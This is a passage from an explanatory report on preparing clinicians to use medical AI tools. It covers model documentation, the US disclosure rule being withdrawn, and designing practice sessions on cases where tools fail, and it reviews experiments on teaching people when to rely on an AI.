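Most makers will not write such a rule, so trainers usually have to start from existing documents. Google introduced the Model Card, a one- or two-page record of a model's training data, intended uses and performance, mainly for other developers. Model Facts adapts the idea for clinicians. Its format is based on the boxes that summarise a medicine's benefits and risks, and it includes guidance on when not to use the model. TRIPOD-AI is a checklist for researchers who publish studies of prediction models and was not designed for use at the bedside.

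Mingels and colleagues showed all three, filled in for the same model, to eight Dutch hospital clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. The clinicians first wanted to know whether their patient resembled the patients in the training data. To judge this, they needed to know where the data came from, how many patients it covered and whom the developers had left out. One said a busy doctor could easily forget, for example, that a model does not apply in pregnancy or to people with a body mass index over 30.

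They found the area under the curve hard to use, even when they understood it. "I can't immediately say whether it's good or not, right?" one said. They preferred sensitivity and specificity at the threshold where a decision changes, or just the number of false alarms. They also wanted specific warnings. The AI experts agreed that developers often write the warnings too vaguely, and said that developers without clinical training find it hard to judge which limitations matter.

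The participants liked the Model Card least and the first page of Model Facts most. But Model Facts left out the size and make-up of the training group. TRIPOD-AI included these details, but in language that some clinicians found too technical. The participants wanted a short summary inside the software, with more detail for anyone who looked for it. They disagreed about whether the software should block its use on unsuitable patients or show a pop-up warning. Some thought clinicians should decide for themselves, and others expected colleagues to ignore yet another pop-up.

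The participants were a small group of mostly interested volunteers, and they all saw the documents in the same order, which may have affected their preferences. The study also recorded clinicians' preferences without measuring their understanding. Mingels and colleagues cite earlier research in which readers did not understand the performance table in Model Facts, so a department should test its summary on a few nurses and doctors before the tool goes live.

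A summary of the second Epic sepsis model for Michigan might look like this. The entries come from the 2026 study, except for the last, which is invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimates the risk of sepsis in adults, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes |
| When not to rely on it | In the first hour, if there is no blood count |
| Tested here on | 32,642 visits, November 2024 to March 2025 |
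| Ground truth | Failing organs plus treatment for infection, taken from the records; no doctor reviewed each case |
| Flags at a threshold of 14 | About one flagged patient in eight has sepsis |
| Missed cases | More than half of all sepsis cases get no flag beforehand |
| Not known | Whether it reduces deaths; how accuracy differs between the emergency department and the wards |
| What to do | Examine a flagged patient. If you suspect sepsis without a flag, act anyway |

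### The American disclosure rule

A federal rule has given American hospitals access to much of this information for nearly two years. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record systems, and certified systems support care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about the tool, including who built and paid for it, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks, and how well it performed in tests. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

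ONC's HTI-5 rule will end both requirements when it takes effect on December 28, 2026, a date that GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms. ONC had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it dropped only 14, but it still removed the disclosure requirement.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the summaries while caring for patients, that compliance was a burden that discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that the summaries mainly helped the hospital teams that buy tools and check their safety. Nonalgorithmic adds that many predictive tools in record systems fall outside the FDA's device review.

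ONC was probably right that clinicians make little use of this information at the bedside. The Dutch clinicians also said they and their colleagues had little time to read about a model, and the pathologists could not use the figures when they did read them. But that is a reason for someone to turn the information into training, and no one can do that if the hospital doesn't have it. From the end of December, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to require them in its contract with the maker, and again for each update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the maker provides.

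### When a committee has approved the tool

Busy staff may object that studying the evidence for a tool is not their job. Nurses give medicines without having read the trials, because experts have judged the medicines safe and effective. Likewise, if the hospital's AI committee has studied the evidence and approved a tool, having hundreds of people study that evidence again seems wasteful.

The objection is right about much of the material in this section. Nurses do not need to know what an area under the curve is, or how researchers identified sepsis in old records. A committee with a statistician will judge these things better, and nurses would use the hour better by practicing with the tool.

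A nurse who gives a medicine knows what it is for, who must not have it and which side effects to look for. Staff need the equivalent facts about a tool, which also come from its evaluation, because they face decisions that a committee cannot make in advance. For example, a committee may have decided that the sepsis model is good enough for the emergency department, where a patient then arrives confused and shivering, without a blood count or a flag. The nurse has to know that, without a blood count, the missing flag is not evidence against sepsis.

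Approval may also mean less than staff assume. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without testing them locally. A committee may have approved an earlier version, or relied entirely on the maker's figures. Staff can ask whether the tool was tested at their hospital and when, which a committee that has done its work can answer in seconds.

Approval also does not necessarily settle who is responsible. In *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, Vaidya (2026) describes a brief in which the American Medical Association gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities for clinical AI and argues that each should be accountable for its own part. On that view, a hospital's approval of a tool does not relieve a doctor of responsibility for using it on an unsuitable patient.

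It makes sense for the committee and the clinical lead to study the full evaluation and for everyone else to learn its practical conclusions. The Michigan emergency nurse would learn when to disregard the score, how often a flag is right, how many cases get no flag, and what to do in each situation. Staff who want to see the full evaluation should be able to, because some will ask good questions about it and may notice that the patients on their own ward differ from those in the test.

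## Practice on curated cases: how a session is built

The pathologists in Google's study learned their grading rule from slides, whereas practice on curated cases teaches the same kind of material by example. Staff look at a past or constructed case with the tool's output, decide what they would do, and then learn the ground truth. After enough cases, they should recognise the tool's failure patterns (the describable kinds of case on which it errs unusually often) and know when its advice is worth following.

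Shafique, Chaudhry and Towbin (2023) proposed a similar goal for radiologists in *Are the Pilots Onboard?*, but did not test it in an experiment. They argued that radiologists should learn an algorithm's inputs, outputs and possible failures, and should keep up their own diagnostic skill for when the algorithm fails.

Trainers choose practice cases for their teaching value, so nobody should use a practice set to calculate the tool's accuracy. A hospital needs cases in their natural proportions to measure accuracy.

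An assessor examining clinicians withholds the answers and sets a pass mark. Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Radiology AI training and assessment* that the British specialist examination for radiologists could one day include X-rays with an AI reading that is sometimes wrong. Practice cases can look identical to exam cases, but learners must be free to make mistakes on them.

Hospitals can also use AI to teach diagnosis itself. In *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 576 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital learned to find lung cancer on CT scans. Those who had AI help during training were more accurate afterwards, both with the AI and without it. But they made more errors in common than novices who had the AI only during diagnosis. The novices were learning to read scans, so the AI's correct answers were useful to them. Staff preparing for go-live can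 already read scans and need to see some cases in which the tool is wrong.

### Choosing the cases and the format

Research papers are the best record of how people run such sessions, because researchers usually train readers before testing them with a tool. Many of the descriptions lack the detail a hospital would need to copy the training. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, each reader "completed a standardized training session," and in *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer*, radiologists "received comprehensive training." Neither phrase specifies how many cases to prepare.

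Papers that report the number of practice cases often give a small one. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) showed nine Munich radiologists five sample cases. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* describes a presentation followed by a five-case pilot. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four French radiologists half an hour with ten cases and a one-page summary of the tool's performance and common failures.

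Clinicians can learn what a mark on an image looks like from five cases, but five are too few to learn how a tool fails unless someone chooses them for that purpose. If a tool errs on one case in ten, a random set of five contains no errors 59% of the time, and a random set of ten contains none 35% of the time.

**Where the cases come from.** The tool's maker can supply cases quickly, but errors depend on the product and the site. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* (Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen, 2025) presents a collection of images from a Welsh health board that shows what a local library could look like. The board's commercial chest X-ray tool marked nipples, shoulder blades and blood vessels seen end-on as lung nodules, and it reported fluid around the lungs on an underexposed image of a normal patient. Heart monitor leads did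 not cause false alarms there, although they regularly did for the Thai radiologists described earlier. A trainer who used the Thai list in Wales would therefore be warning staff about a problem they may not have.

The collection also includes cases the tool got right. One man's X-ray was reported as normal, but the tool circled a suspicious spot low in his right lung. Almost four years later, a CT scan showed advanced cancer there. Cases like this belong in a practice set because they show how ignoring a correct mark can harm a patient.

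Silent running is a good source of recent local cases, but the ground truth for a mammogram may take years to establish. Trainers then have to use old images and run the current version of the software on them, because that is the version staff will use.

Most documented sessions come from radiology. For a deterioration score, a case should show only what had been entered in the chart by a particular hour, or learners will judge the tool with hindsight. For a language model, a trainer can write a patient's notes and save the model's real reply. Errors the trainer invents may not resemble the model's own.

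**How often the tool is wrong**

All five of Kim and colleagues' sample cases showed correct findings by the software, partly to "cultivate trust in the tool's accuracy." The radiologists then read 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false mark. The three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spots in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 either way.

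The study examined automation bias, and all participants had the same introduction, so the sample cases may not have caused the change. But a department that showed its newest staff only the tool's successes would prepare them badly for the first false mark they see.

A set of only errors has the opposite fault, and the way a trainer collects the errors can leave some out. Hodder, a medical student writing for the American College of Radiology, suggests a session in which residents review head scans that the hospital's own AI has flagged for bleeding, then say whether they agree and why. This is a good exercise for false alarms, but residents who saw only flagged scans would never see a bleed that the tool had missed.

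**Whether learners answer first.** A learner who sees the tool's answer straight away can nod along without finding out what they would have decided. It is more informative to record an answer before the output appears and another one after it:

| Alone | Tool | Final answer | What to discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | What made the tool's answer persuasive? |
| Right | Wrong | Right | What gave the error away? |
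| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Why did the learner reject good advice? |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Would the learner have missed this without the tool? |

Answering twice takes longer and may not match the real workflow. Kim and colleagues told their radiologists to look at the software's marks before the original images. A department that works this way should end the session with some cases in that order, because that is how staff will be working when they have to notice a mistake.

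Trainers can give the answers after each case or at the end of the session. Learners who get the answer after each case can look at the image again while they still remember their reasoning. Waiting until the end is closer to real work, where nobody confirms a decision on the spot. A trainer can do both by giving answers case by case at first and holding them back for the final set of cases. If the correct answer is itself uncertain, as with a sepsis label taken from old records, the trainer should say so instead of marking a reasonable answer wrong.

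A session can be led by a supervisor or run on software alone. Software can mark answers as wrong, but an experienced colleague can also notice when a learner gets the right answer for a bad reason. For example, a resident might correctly reject a mark because "the AI always overcalls," but the same reasoning would lead them to dismiss a real bleed. But supervisors are expensive, and a nurse who joins in March can't wait for a group session in June. One compromise is for staff to work through the cases alone and then meet to discuss the ones that many of them got wrong.

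### The NHS breast screening study

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger practice set and records in detail what its users did next. In the NHS programme, two people read each mammogram, and some cases then go to arbitration, which decides whether to recall the woman for tests. One of the two London centres in the study sends only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sends every case that either reader wants to recall.

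The researchers took old mammograms from 50,000 women and replaced the second reader's opinion with that of a Google AI tool. They recruited 22 readers (18 radiologists and four consultant radiographers) to arbitrate in pairs, and none of the readers' decisions affected patients. The readers had 13.5 years of experience on average, but only one had used AI before. Altogether they arbitrated 8,732 cases, some with the AI's opinion and others with two human opinions for comparison.

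Google trained the readers, as a tool's maker would in practice, with a 10-minute video and 100 cases from a screening centre outside the study. Each case showed the tool's decision, whether the woman had cancer and, if so, where it was. The paper does not give the number of tool errors among the 100. The research team then ran a pilot with 28 more cases to teach readers the viewing software and check the paperwork, questions and timing. Because the pilot was a rehearsal of the study, only the 100 cases count as practice in judging the tool.

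With the AI as second reader, final decisions were about as accurate as with two human readers. People did 46% fewer initial readings, but arbitrations rose by 53%. Readers removed most of the tool's false alarms, overruling 2,307 of its 3,124 recalls of women without cancer.

They also overruled 93 recalls of women who did have cancer. Thirteen of these cancers had been found at the original screening. Another 28 were interval cancers, which appear between screenings, and 52 were found at the next round, about three years later. Upholding the recalls in these last two groups could have led to earlier diagnosis. Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader together recalled 32% of the women with interval cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, those figures fell to 9% and 6%.

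It would be too simple to blame the readers for all 93. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of the women, and the researchers compared it with the tool's marks:

| What the tool had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other spots | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| The wrong place | 36 |

In the last group, the tool marked a harmless spot, and its recall was correct only because the woman had cancer elsewhere. A reader who examined the spot and found nothing suspicious judged the evidence properly. Recalling the woman might still have led to the diagnosis, but trainers could not reasonably teach readers to recall women because of harmless spots.

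Earlier mammograms may explain some of the other decisions, because readers could compare the new images with those from the previous round and the tool could not. An area that has not changed in three years looks reassuring, but it is sometimes cancer. About three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all cases arbitrated with AI.

By the end, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey "somewhat trusted" the tool, and only two trusted it very much or not at all. Twelve thought it unreliable because it marked too many calcifications (small calcium deposits), and 12 thought it unreliable when there were earlier images. Readers had worked out failure patterns of their own. They also thought more training might help them judge when to trust the tool, and Warren and colleagues suggest telling readers how its predictions turned out.

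All 22 readers had the same training, so the study can't measure the session's effect, including whether it led them to overrule more or fewer cancers.

The results can help trainers choose cases for the next session. A general message to trust the tool more would be a mistake, because readers were right in 96% of the 2,400 cases in which they overruled it. The cases of the 24 women whose cancer was the only thing the tool marked would be more useful, but trainers would have to show them alongside similar-looking false alarms so that learners could look for a difference. Learners may not find one, as Warren and colleagues raise the possibility that readers could not see why the tool recommended recall. If so, more practice would achieve little, and the maker would do better to change the display, for example by showing the tool's confidence in each mark.

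### Choosing which failures to teach

A tool's errors rarely fall into a few neat groups, and staff can remember only a few. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) defines two measures for choosing which groups to teach. The paper studies language models, but the measures suit any tool whose answers someone can mark right or wrong.

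Coverage is the share of all the tool's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong cases within the pattern divided by the number of right ones:

coverage = wrong cases in the pattern ÷ all wrong cases

error ratio = wrong cases in the pattern ÷ right cases in the pattern

Suppose a hospital tests a tool on 1,000 local cases and finds 100 errors. Staff sorting through them notice two possible patterns:

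| | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 30 | 30 | 30% | 1 |
| Pattern B | 40 | 360 | 40% | 0.11 |
| All cases | 100 | 900 | 100% | 0.11 |

Learning to recognise pattern B does not help a clinician judge when to be careful, because the tool is wrong in one pattern B case out of ten, the same as its overall error rate. Pattern B contains 40% of the errors because it contains 40% of the cases. A trainer who looked only at the errors would probably still choose it, because it accounts for more of them.

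The tool is wrong in 30 of the 60 pattern A cases, so staff who double-checked them all would have the chance to correct one error for every two checks. With pattern B they would need ten checks for each error. Pattern A is clearly the one to teach, but 70 of the 100 errors lie outside it, so staff must not conclude that everything else is safe.

A high error ratio isn't enough reason to teach a pattern either. A pattern with four wrong cases and one right one has a ratio of 4, but it covers only 4% of the errors, and with so few cases the ratio could easily be due to chance. Trainers should check any pattern they find on a fresh batch of cases before teaching it.

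Stringham and colleagues used a minimum ratio of 0.5, meaning the tool is wrong in at least one of every three cases. They stress that the right minimum depends on the use, and that in medical diagnosis a ratio of 0.33, or one error in four cases, may deserve a warning. Very accurate tools may have no pattern above 0.5 yet still fail in rare ways that staff should know about.

These measures also show the limits of a library of errors. Images of false alarms over nipple shadows show that the problem exists, but calculating the error ratio also requires a count of the nipple shadows the tool handled correctly, which means keeping the routine cases too.

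Sossavi and colleagues classified every mark that a commercial mammography tool made in their study, so it is possible to calculate both measures for its false marks:

| What the tool marked | Wrong marks | Right marks | Share of all wrong marks | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications | 105 | 16 | 35% | 6.6 |
| Asymmetry or a denser area | 99 | 3 | 33% | 33 |
| Larger calcifications | 33 | 0 | 11% | No right marks |
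| Mass | 29 | 92 | 10% | 0.3 |
| Normal tissue | 23 | 0 | 8% | No right marks |
| Distortion | 15 | 5 | 5% | 3 |

The top two rows look like obvious choices because they contain two-thirds of the false marks and have high error ratios. But the tool also marked microcalcifications correctly 16 times, and these specks can be the only visible sign of an early cancer. Clinicians should learn to examine the marked specks closely rather than dismiss them.

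Trainers also need to consider which errors staff already catch. Second readers corrected 63% of the false marks on larger calcifications and 46% of those on microcalcifications, but only 21% of those on harmless masses. All of them had seen the one-page summary of common failures. False marks on harmless masses make up a tenth of all false marks, but they may deserve more practice time than those on larger calcifications because readers correct them less often.

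The table leaves out the eight cancers that the tool failed to mark, seven of which were masses. A radiologist who learned from the table that the tool is good at masses could be wrongly reassured by an unmarked breast. False alarms and misses therefore need separate tables and separate practice cases.

The patterns also change with the software. Stringham and colleagues compared language models on school mathematics problems sorted by the skill required. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo had five kinds of problem with a ratio of at least 0.5, which covered 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, covering 11%. A teacher therefore has less to explain about the newer model, but most of its errors fall outside any pattern a user could learn. Automatic methods for finding these patterns gave mixed results, so a hospital still needs people who know the clinical work to sort the errors, and to sort them again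 after a major update.

### The cost of an enriched case mix

Serious conditions are often rare, so trainers add extra ill patients to a practice set. In ordinary breast screening, a reader might look at 100 mammograms without seeing a cancer, and few departments have time to train that way. The added cases make the tool's flags seem more reliable than they are in ordinary use. For a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 89% of flags are correct when half the patients are ill, but fewer than 5% are correct when six in 1,000 are ill.

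The French study shows how large the difference can be with real readers. Its researchers had deliberately included many cancers, and 56% of the breasts that second readers finally recalled contained one. Adjusted to a screening population in which 0.6% have cancer, the figure was about 3%.

The same adjustment also changes the ratio of right to wrong marks. In the study, the tool made about three right marks on masses for every wrong one. After the adjustment, there would be roughly 14 wrong marks for every right one, assuming that all the wrong marks were in healthy breasts. A trainer who wants to know which patterns matter on the ward should count them in unselected local cases.

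A distorted mix of cases may also change how people read them. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports an experiment in which radiologists read the same 100 mammograms twice, first slipped into their normal workflow, where about 1% of women had cancer, and later in a laboratory, where half did. They missed more of the cancers when cancer was rare. In the laboratory they also knew they were in a study, which could account for part of the difference.

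Practice can also make readers too ready to call images abnormal. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists worked through a training set with immediate feedback and then read a second set. Their sensitivity was 11.4% higher on the second set, but their specificity was 18.5% lower. Either they had become readier to call images abnormal or the second set's normal cases were harder to recognize, and we can't tell which from this comparison. Neither set involved an AI tool. Still, the result is a reason to measure specificity after a session as well as the number of cancers learners find.

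One Australian radiologist interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* complained that academic training seldom teaches people to read normal cases. Training on an AI tool can have the same gap, even though staff will most often see normal cases with a false mark.

The simplest remedy is to tell learners about the mix of cases. Researchers often withhold this to avoid influencing the results. Readers in the lung screening study knew that the set contained extra cancers but not how many, and readers in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a Singapore study, did not know that there were any extra. A trainer has no reason to withhold it and can put the real figure next to each flagged case, such as "here, about one flag in 20 is right."

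Telling learners a figure may not be enough to change what they expect after an hour of cases that don't match it. A second remedy is to include a run of consecutive flagged cases from the hospital's own records. With the screening tool above, 20 flags in a row would contain about one cancer. Learners would experience the usual series of false alarms without reading the 170 or so unflagged mammograms in between.

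For the hospital with 100 errors in 1,000 cases, a session might look like this:

| Part | Cases | Tool wrong | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 12 | 6 | Recognise the pattern and tell its right cases from its wrong ones |
| Other cases | 14 | 1 | See how the tool usually performs outside the pattern |
| Consecutive flags | 20 | As they come | Learn what a flag is worth here |

The first two parts keep the tool's real error rates inside and outside pattern A, but they contain far too many pattern A cases. As a result, the tool is wrong in 7 of the 26 cases in these parts, or 27%, when its true overall error rate is 10%. The trainer should mix the two parts so that learners have to spot the pattern themselves, and then explain that it makes up only 6% of real cases. If the two parts include no patients the tool missed, the hospital should add a few. At a minute and a half per case,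 the 46 cases would take a little over an hour.

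## Experiments on teaching people with example cases

A session on curated cases takes staff away from patients for an hour or more, so hospitals need to know whether it works. These sessions are based on the idea that people who see where a tool succeeds and fails form a better rule for when to follow it. Most experiments on this idea have tested members of the public on short online tasks. A few have tested students of engineering, dentistry or radiography, and one included qualified radiographers.

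### How one example could change later decisions

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a model of how such teaching works. They separate a person's skill at the task from their rule for choosing between their own answer and the tool's, and assume that the lessons leave the skill unchanged. The rule begins as a habit, such as using the tool only when unsure. Each teaching example replaces the habit for similar cases, and the habit remains for all others.

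Suppose a doctor normally trusts a chest X-ray tool. In training, the doctor sees the tool mistake a nipple shadow for a lung nodule and learns to overrule it on similar marks. A mark over a rib resembles nothing in the practice set, so the doctor still trusts the tool there. If a new case resembles several examples with different lessons, the closest examples count for more. Say the case has a similarity of 0.9 to one example that taught the doctor to overrule the tool. It also has similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two examples that taught the doctor to follow it. Those two similarities add up to 1.0, more than 0.9, so the doctor follows the tool.

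A lesson can do harm if people apply it too widely. A doctor who starts dismissing every small round mark low in the chest will eventually dismiss a cancer. Mozannar and colleagues therefore taught each example in four steps:

1. The learner answers the example.
2. The learner sees the correct answer, the tool's answer and whether it was better to use the tool.
3. The learner sees two borderline cases, one to which the lesson applies and one to which it does not, with a list of typical features.
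4. The learner writes down a rule in their own words.

A program picks the examples one at a time, always adding the one that would most improve the joint decisions of person and tool. The researchers proved that, under the model's assumptions, this method achieves at least 63% of the improvement possible with the best set of the same size.

To choose example cases well, the program needs data on where people make mistakes as well as where the tool does. In a simulation, learners started out relying on the tool too much. After 30 examples, they were 6.4 percentage points below the best possible accuracy if the program had full information, and 6.9 points below if it lacked data on their starting habits. If it lacked data on which cases they would get wrong by themselves, they were 13.5 points below, not much better than the 16.7 points for learners who had no lessons. A trainer therefore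 needs both a list of the tool's errors and a record of what staff answer before they see the tool's output.

### Two tests with online workers

The 2021 paper also reports an experiment with 150 workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site, who answered questions about short passages from Wikipedia. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group of 50 took the four-step lessons on nine examples. A second group saw 18 examples with important words highlighted, but no borderline cases. The third group had no lessons.

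Everyone then faced 15 questions, eight of which the AI got wrong, and could either answer or press a button to let the AI answer. Only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the wording matched the correct answer:

| | All questions | Questions people answered themselves | Questions they gave to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step lessons | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
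| Highlighted examples | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| No lessons, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

Overall, people who took the four-step lessons did no better than people who had none. However, the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers, so the result doesn't necessarily mean the lessons failed, and the experiment can't isolate their effect.

Half of the 50 people in the four-step group wrote down the right lessons, naming the topics on which the AI was good or bad. They scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half. Like the pathologists who remembered Google's grading rule, they may simply have been more attentive. Fourteen of the others wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature. One such lesson was that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was only good at questions about musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something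 irrelevant.

Only 14 of the 50 people who saw highlighted examples found the right lessons. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so this is better evidence that the four-step method helps people see a pattern, though it does not show which steps were responsible.

Even people who had found the right lessons often failed to use them. The AI scored only 53.4 on the questions they gave it, getting nearly half of them wrong. Their own notes were on the screen beside each question, so forgetting can't explain this.

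Because so many people had failed to describe the patterns, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents software that describes them. The software looks for groups of cases in which people wrongly use or ignore the AI, and a language model describes each group in a sentence. Learners answer a case from the group, find out whether they and the AI were right, and then read the description and look through more cases. At the end, they repeat any lesson whose case they got wrong.

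The researchers tried this on two tasks with real AI models, with about 50 people in each group. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. Everyone first read a card describing the AI's inputs, outputs, training data and accuracy. During the test, some people also saw on-screen advice to use or ignore the AI on a particular case.

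| Percentage correct | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| People with AI and on-screen advice | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| People with AI, after lessons, with on-screen advice | 79.9 | 73.7 |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 5.2). Both groups had read the card, so practising on cases helped beyond reading a one-page summary. People who took the lessons were also faster, taking 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8.

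The evidence that the descriptions mattered is weaker. Another group practised with feedback on cases chosen by a different program, without descriptions, and reached 80.4%. The 2.2-point gap between that group and the one with full lessons could easily be due to chance. A hospital that cannot describe its tool's failures clearly may still benefit somewhat from letting staff practise and telling them the answers.

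The on-screen advice produced no significant gain in either task, so these results don't support replacing a training session with a warning that appears when it is needed.

The lessons had no effect on people's results on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The AI was about 20 points better than people, and its written explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people could already tell when to be careful. Stringham and colleagues found a third possible reason when they tested the software on failure patterns they already knew. Its descriptions never averaged above 3.25 on a five-point scale for how well they matched those patterns, so some people may have learned inaccurate lessons.

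### Predicting an error and avoiding it

Stringham and colleagues also suspected that accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They repeated the exam-question lessons with 20 people, who said before and after the lessons whether they would use the AI for each question but did not answer the questions themselves. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the AI would be wrong, and the average improvement was large.

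The study had no control group, and people saw the same questions both times, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about them twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried ordinary online workers, but they trusted only two of six to have understood the instructions.

The lessons also made some predictions worse. For questions about moral scenarios, the share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions that did not fit. The exact figures are unreliable because most topics had only one or two questions, but the MIT model predicts this kind of harm when people apply a lesson too widely.

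An invented example shows how people can learn to predict errors without becoming more accurate. A tool judges 100 cases. It is right on 63 of the 70 ordinary cases but on only 12 of the 30 difficult ones, for a total of 75. Staff learn to recognise the difficult cases perfectly and decide all 30 themselves:

| Staff's own accuracy on difficult cases | Difficult cases right | All cases right |
|---|---|---|
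| 30% | 9 | 72 |
| 40% | 12 | 75 |
| 80% | 24 | 87 |

Staff in all three rows have learned the same lesson equally well, but it helps only those who can do better than the tool on difficult cases. People answering exam questions were much weaker than the AI overall, so they had little to gain by ignoring it. People looking for traffic lights were about as good as the AI and had more to gain.

Accuracy can also improve for reasons other than catching the tool's errors. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave 225 online workers one of three tasks and told some of them, while they worked, which cases the AI was bad at. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, some workers were told that the AI was right on only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. A review is either real or fake, so choosing the opposite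 of the AI's answer would have been right on 80% of them. Workers with this information did no better on those reviews than workers without it. They were more accurate overall than people who had no AI, but mainly because they followed the AI on the other reviews.

The warnings worked better in a bird identification task. The AI confused two woodpecker species that people could tell apart by themselves, and people who knew about this error corrected it. But overall accuracy with the warnings was not significantly higher than with the AI alone in any of the three tasks.

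A hospital should therefore measure whether staff can predict the tool's errors after a session and whether their decisions improve. If they can't predict the errors, the session needs better cases. If they can but their decisions are no better, more cases of the same kind will not help. People in these experiments could only use the AI or rely on themselves, but a radiographer who suspects that the tool is wrong about a faint fracture can ask a radiologist or take another view. Knowing when to ask for help may be more useful in a hospital than it was in the experiments.

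### Meeting a failure during training

The studies so far taught people which cases a tool gets wrong. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment by psychologists in Berlin on whether it is enough to tell people that a tool can fail, or whether they have to see it fail. Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The 23 students included in the analysis had spent four hours learning to find and fix faults without the aid.

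All participants were told during training that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten training faults. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned, and saw misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
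| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The warning alone did little to make students watchful until the aid had actually failed once. After that, the students who had only heard the warning were almost as watchful as the others. In a hospital, that first failure could harm a patient, which is a strong argument for letting staff experience a failure in training.

But seeing the aid miss faults in training did not protect the students from the false diagnosis. About three-quarters of them carried out the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who did had looked at all the readings needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who met false diagnoses in training by contrast checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not look for faults more often when the aid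 gave no alert.

These results are a further reason to include misses as well as false alarms in a practice set.

Other researchers are more pessimistic about training. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions." *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* lists exposure to failures among the remedies that have had little success. The Berlin results are compatible with the review's conclusion if "prevented" means removed completely, because training greatly reduced one kind of error in a small group, at least for the first failure, but had no effect on another kind.

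### Radiographers and dental students

The two experiments closest to clinical work are less encouraging, but neither tested whether practice on a tool's errors helps. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people see a poor tool's output and are never told the correct diagnosis. In 2021, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers viewed X-rays of arms and hands online. Each judged three examinations, first without AI help, then with a heat map, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

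When the AI was right, its output raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, accuracy dropped by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers, but neither drop was statistically significant. Over the same three examinations, average trust in the AI fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5 in both groups.

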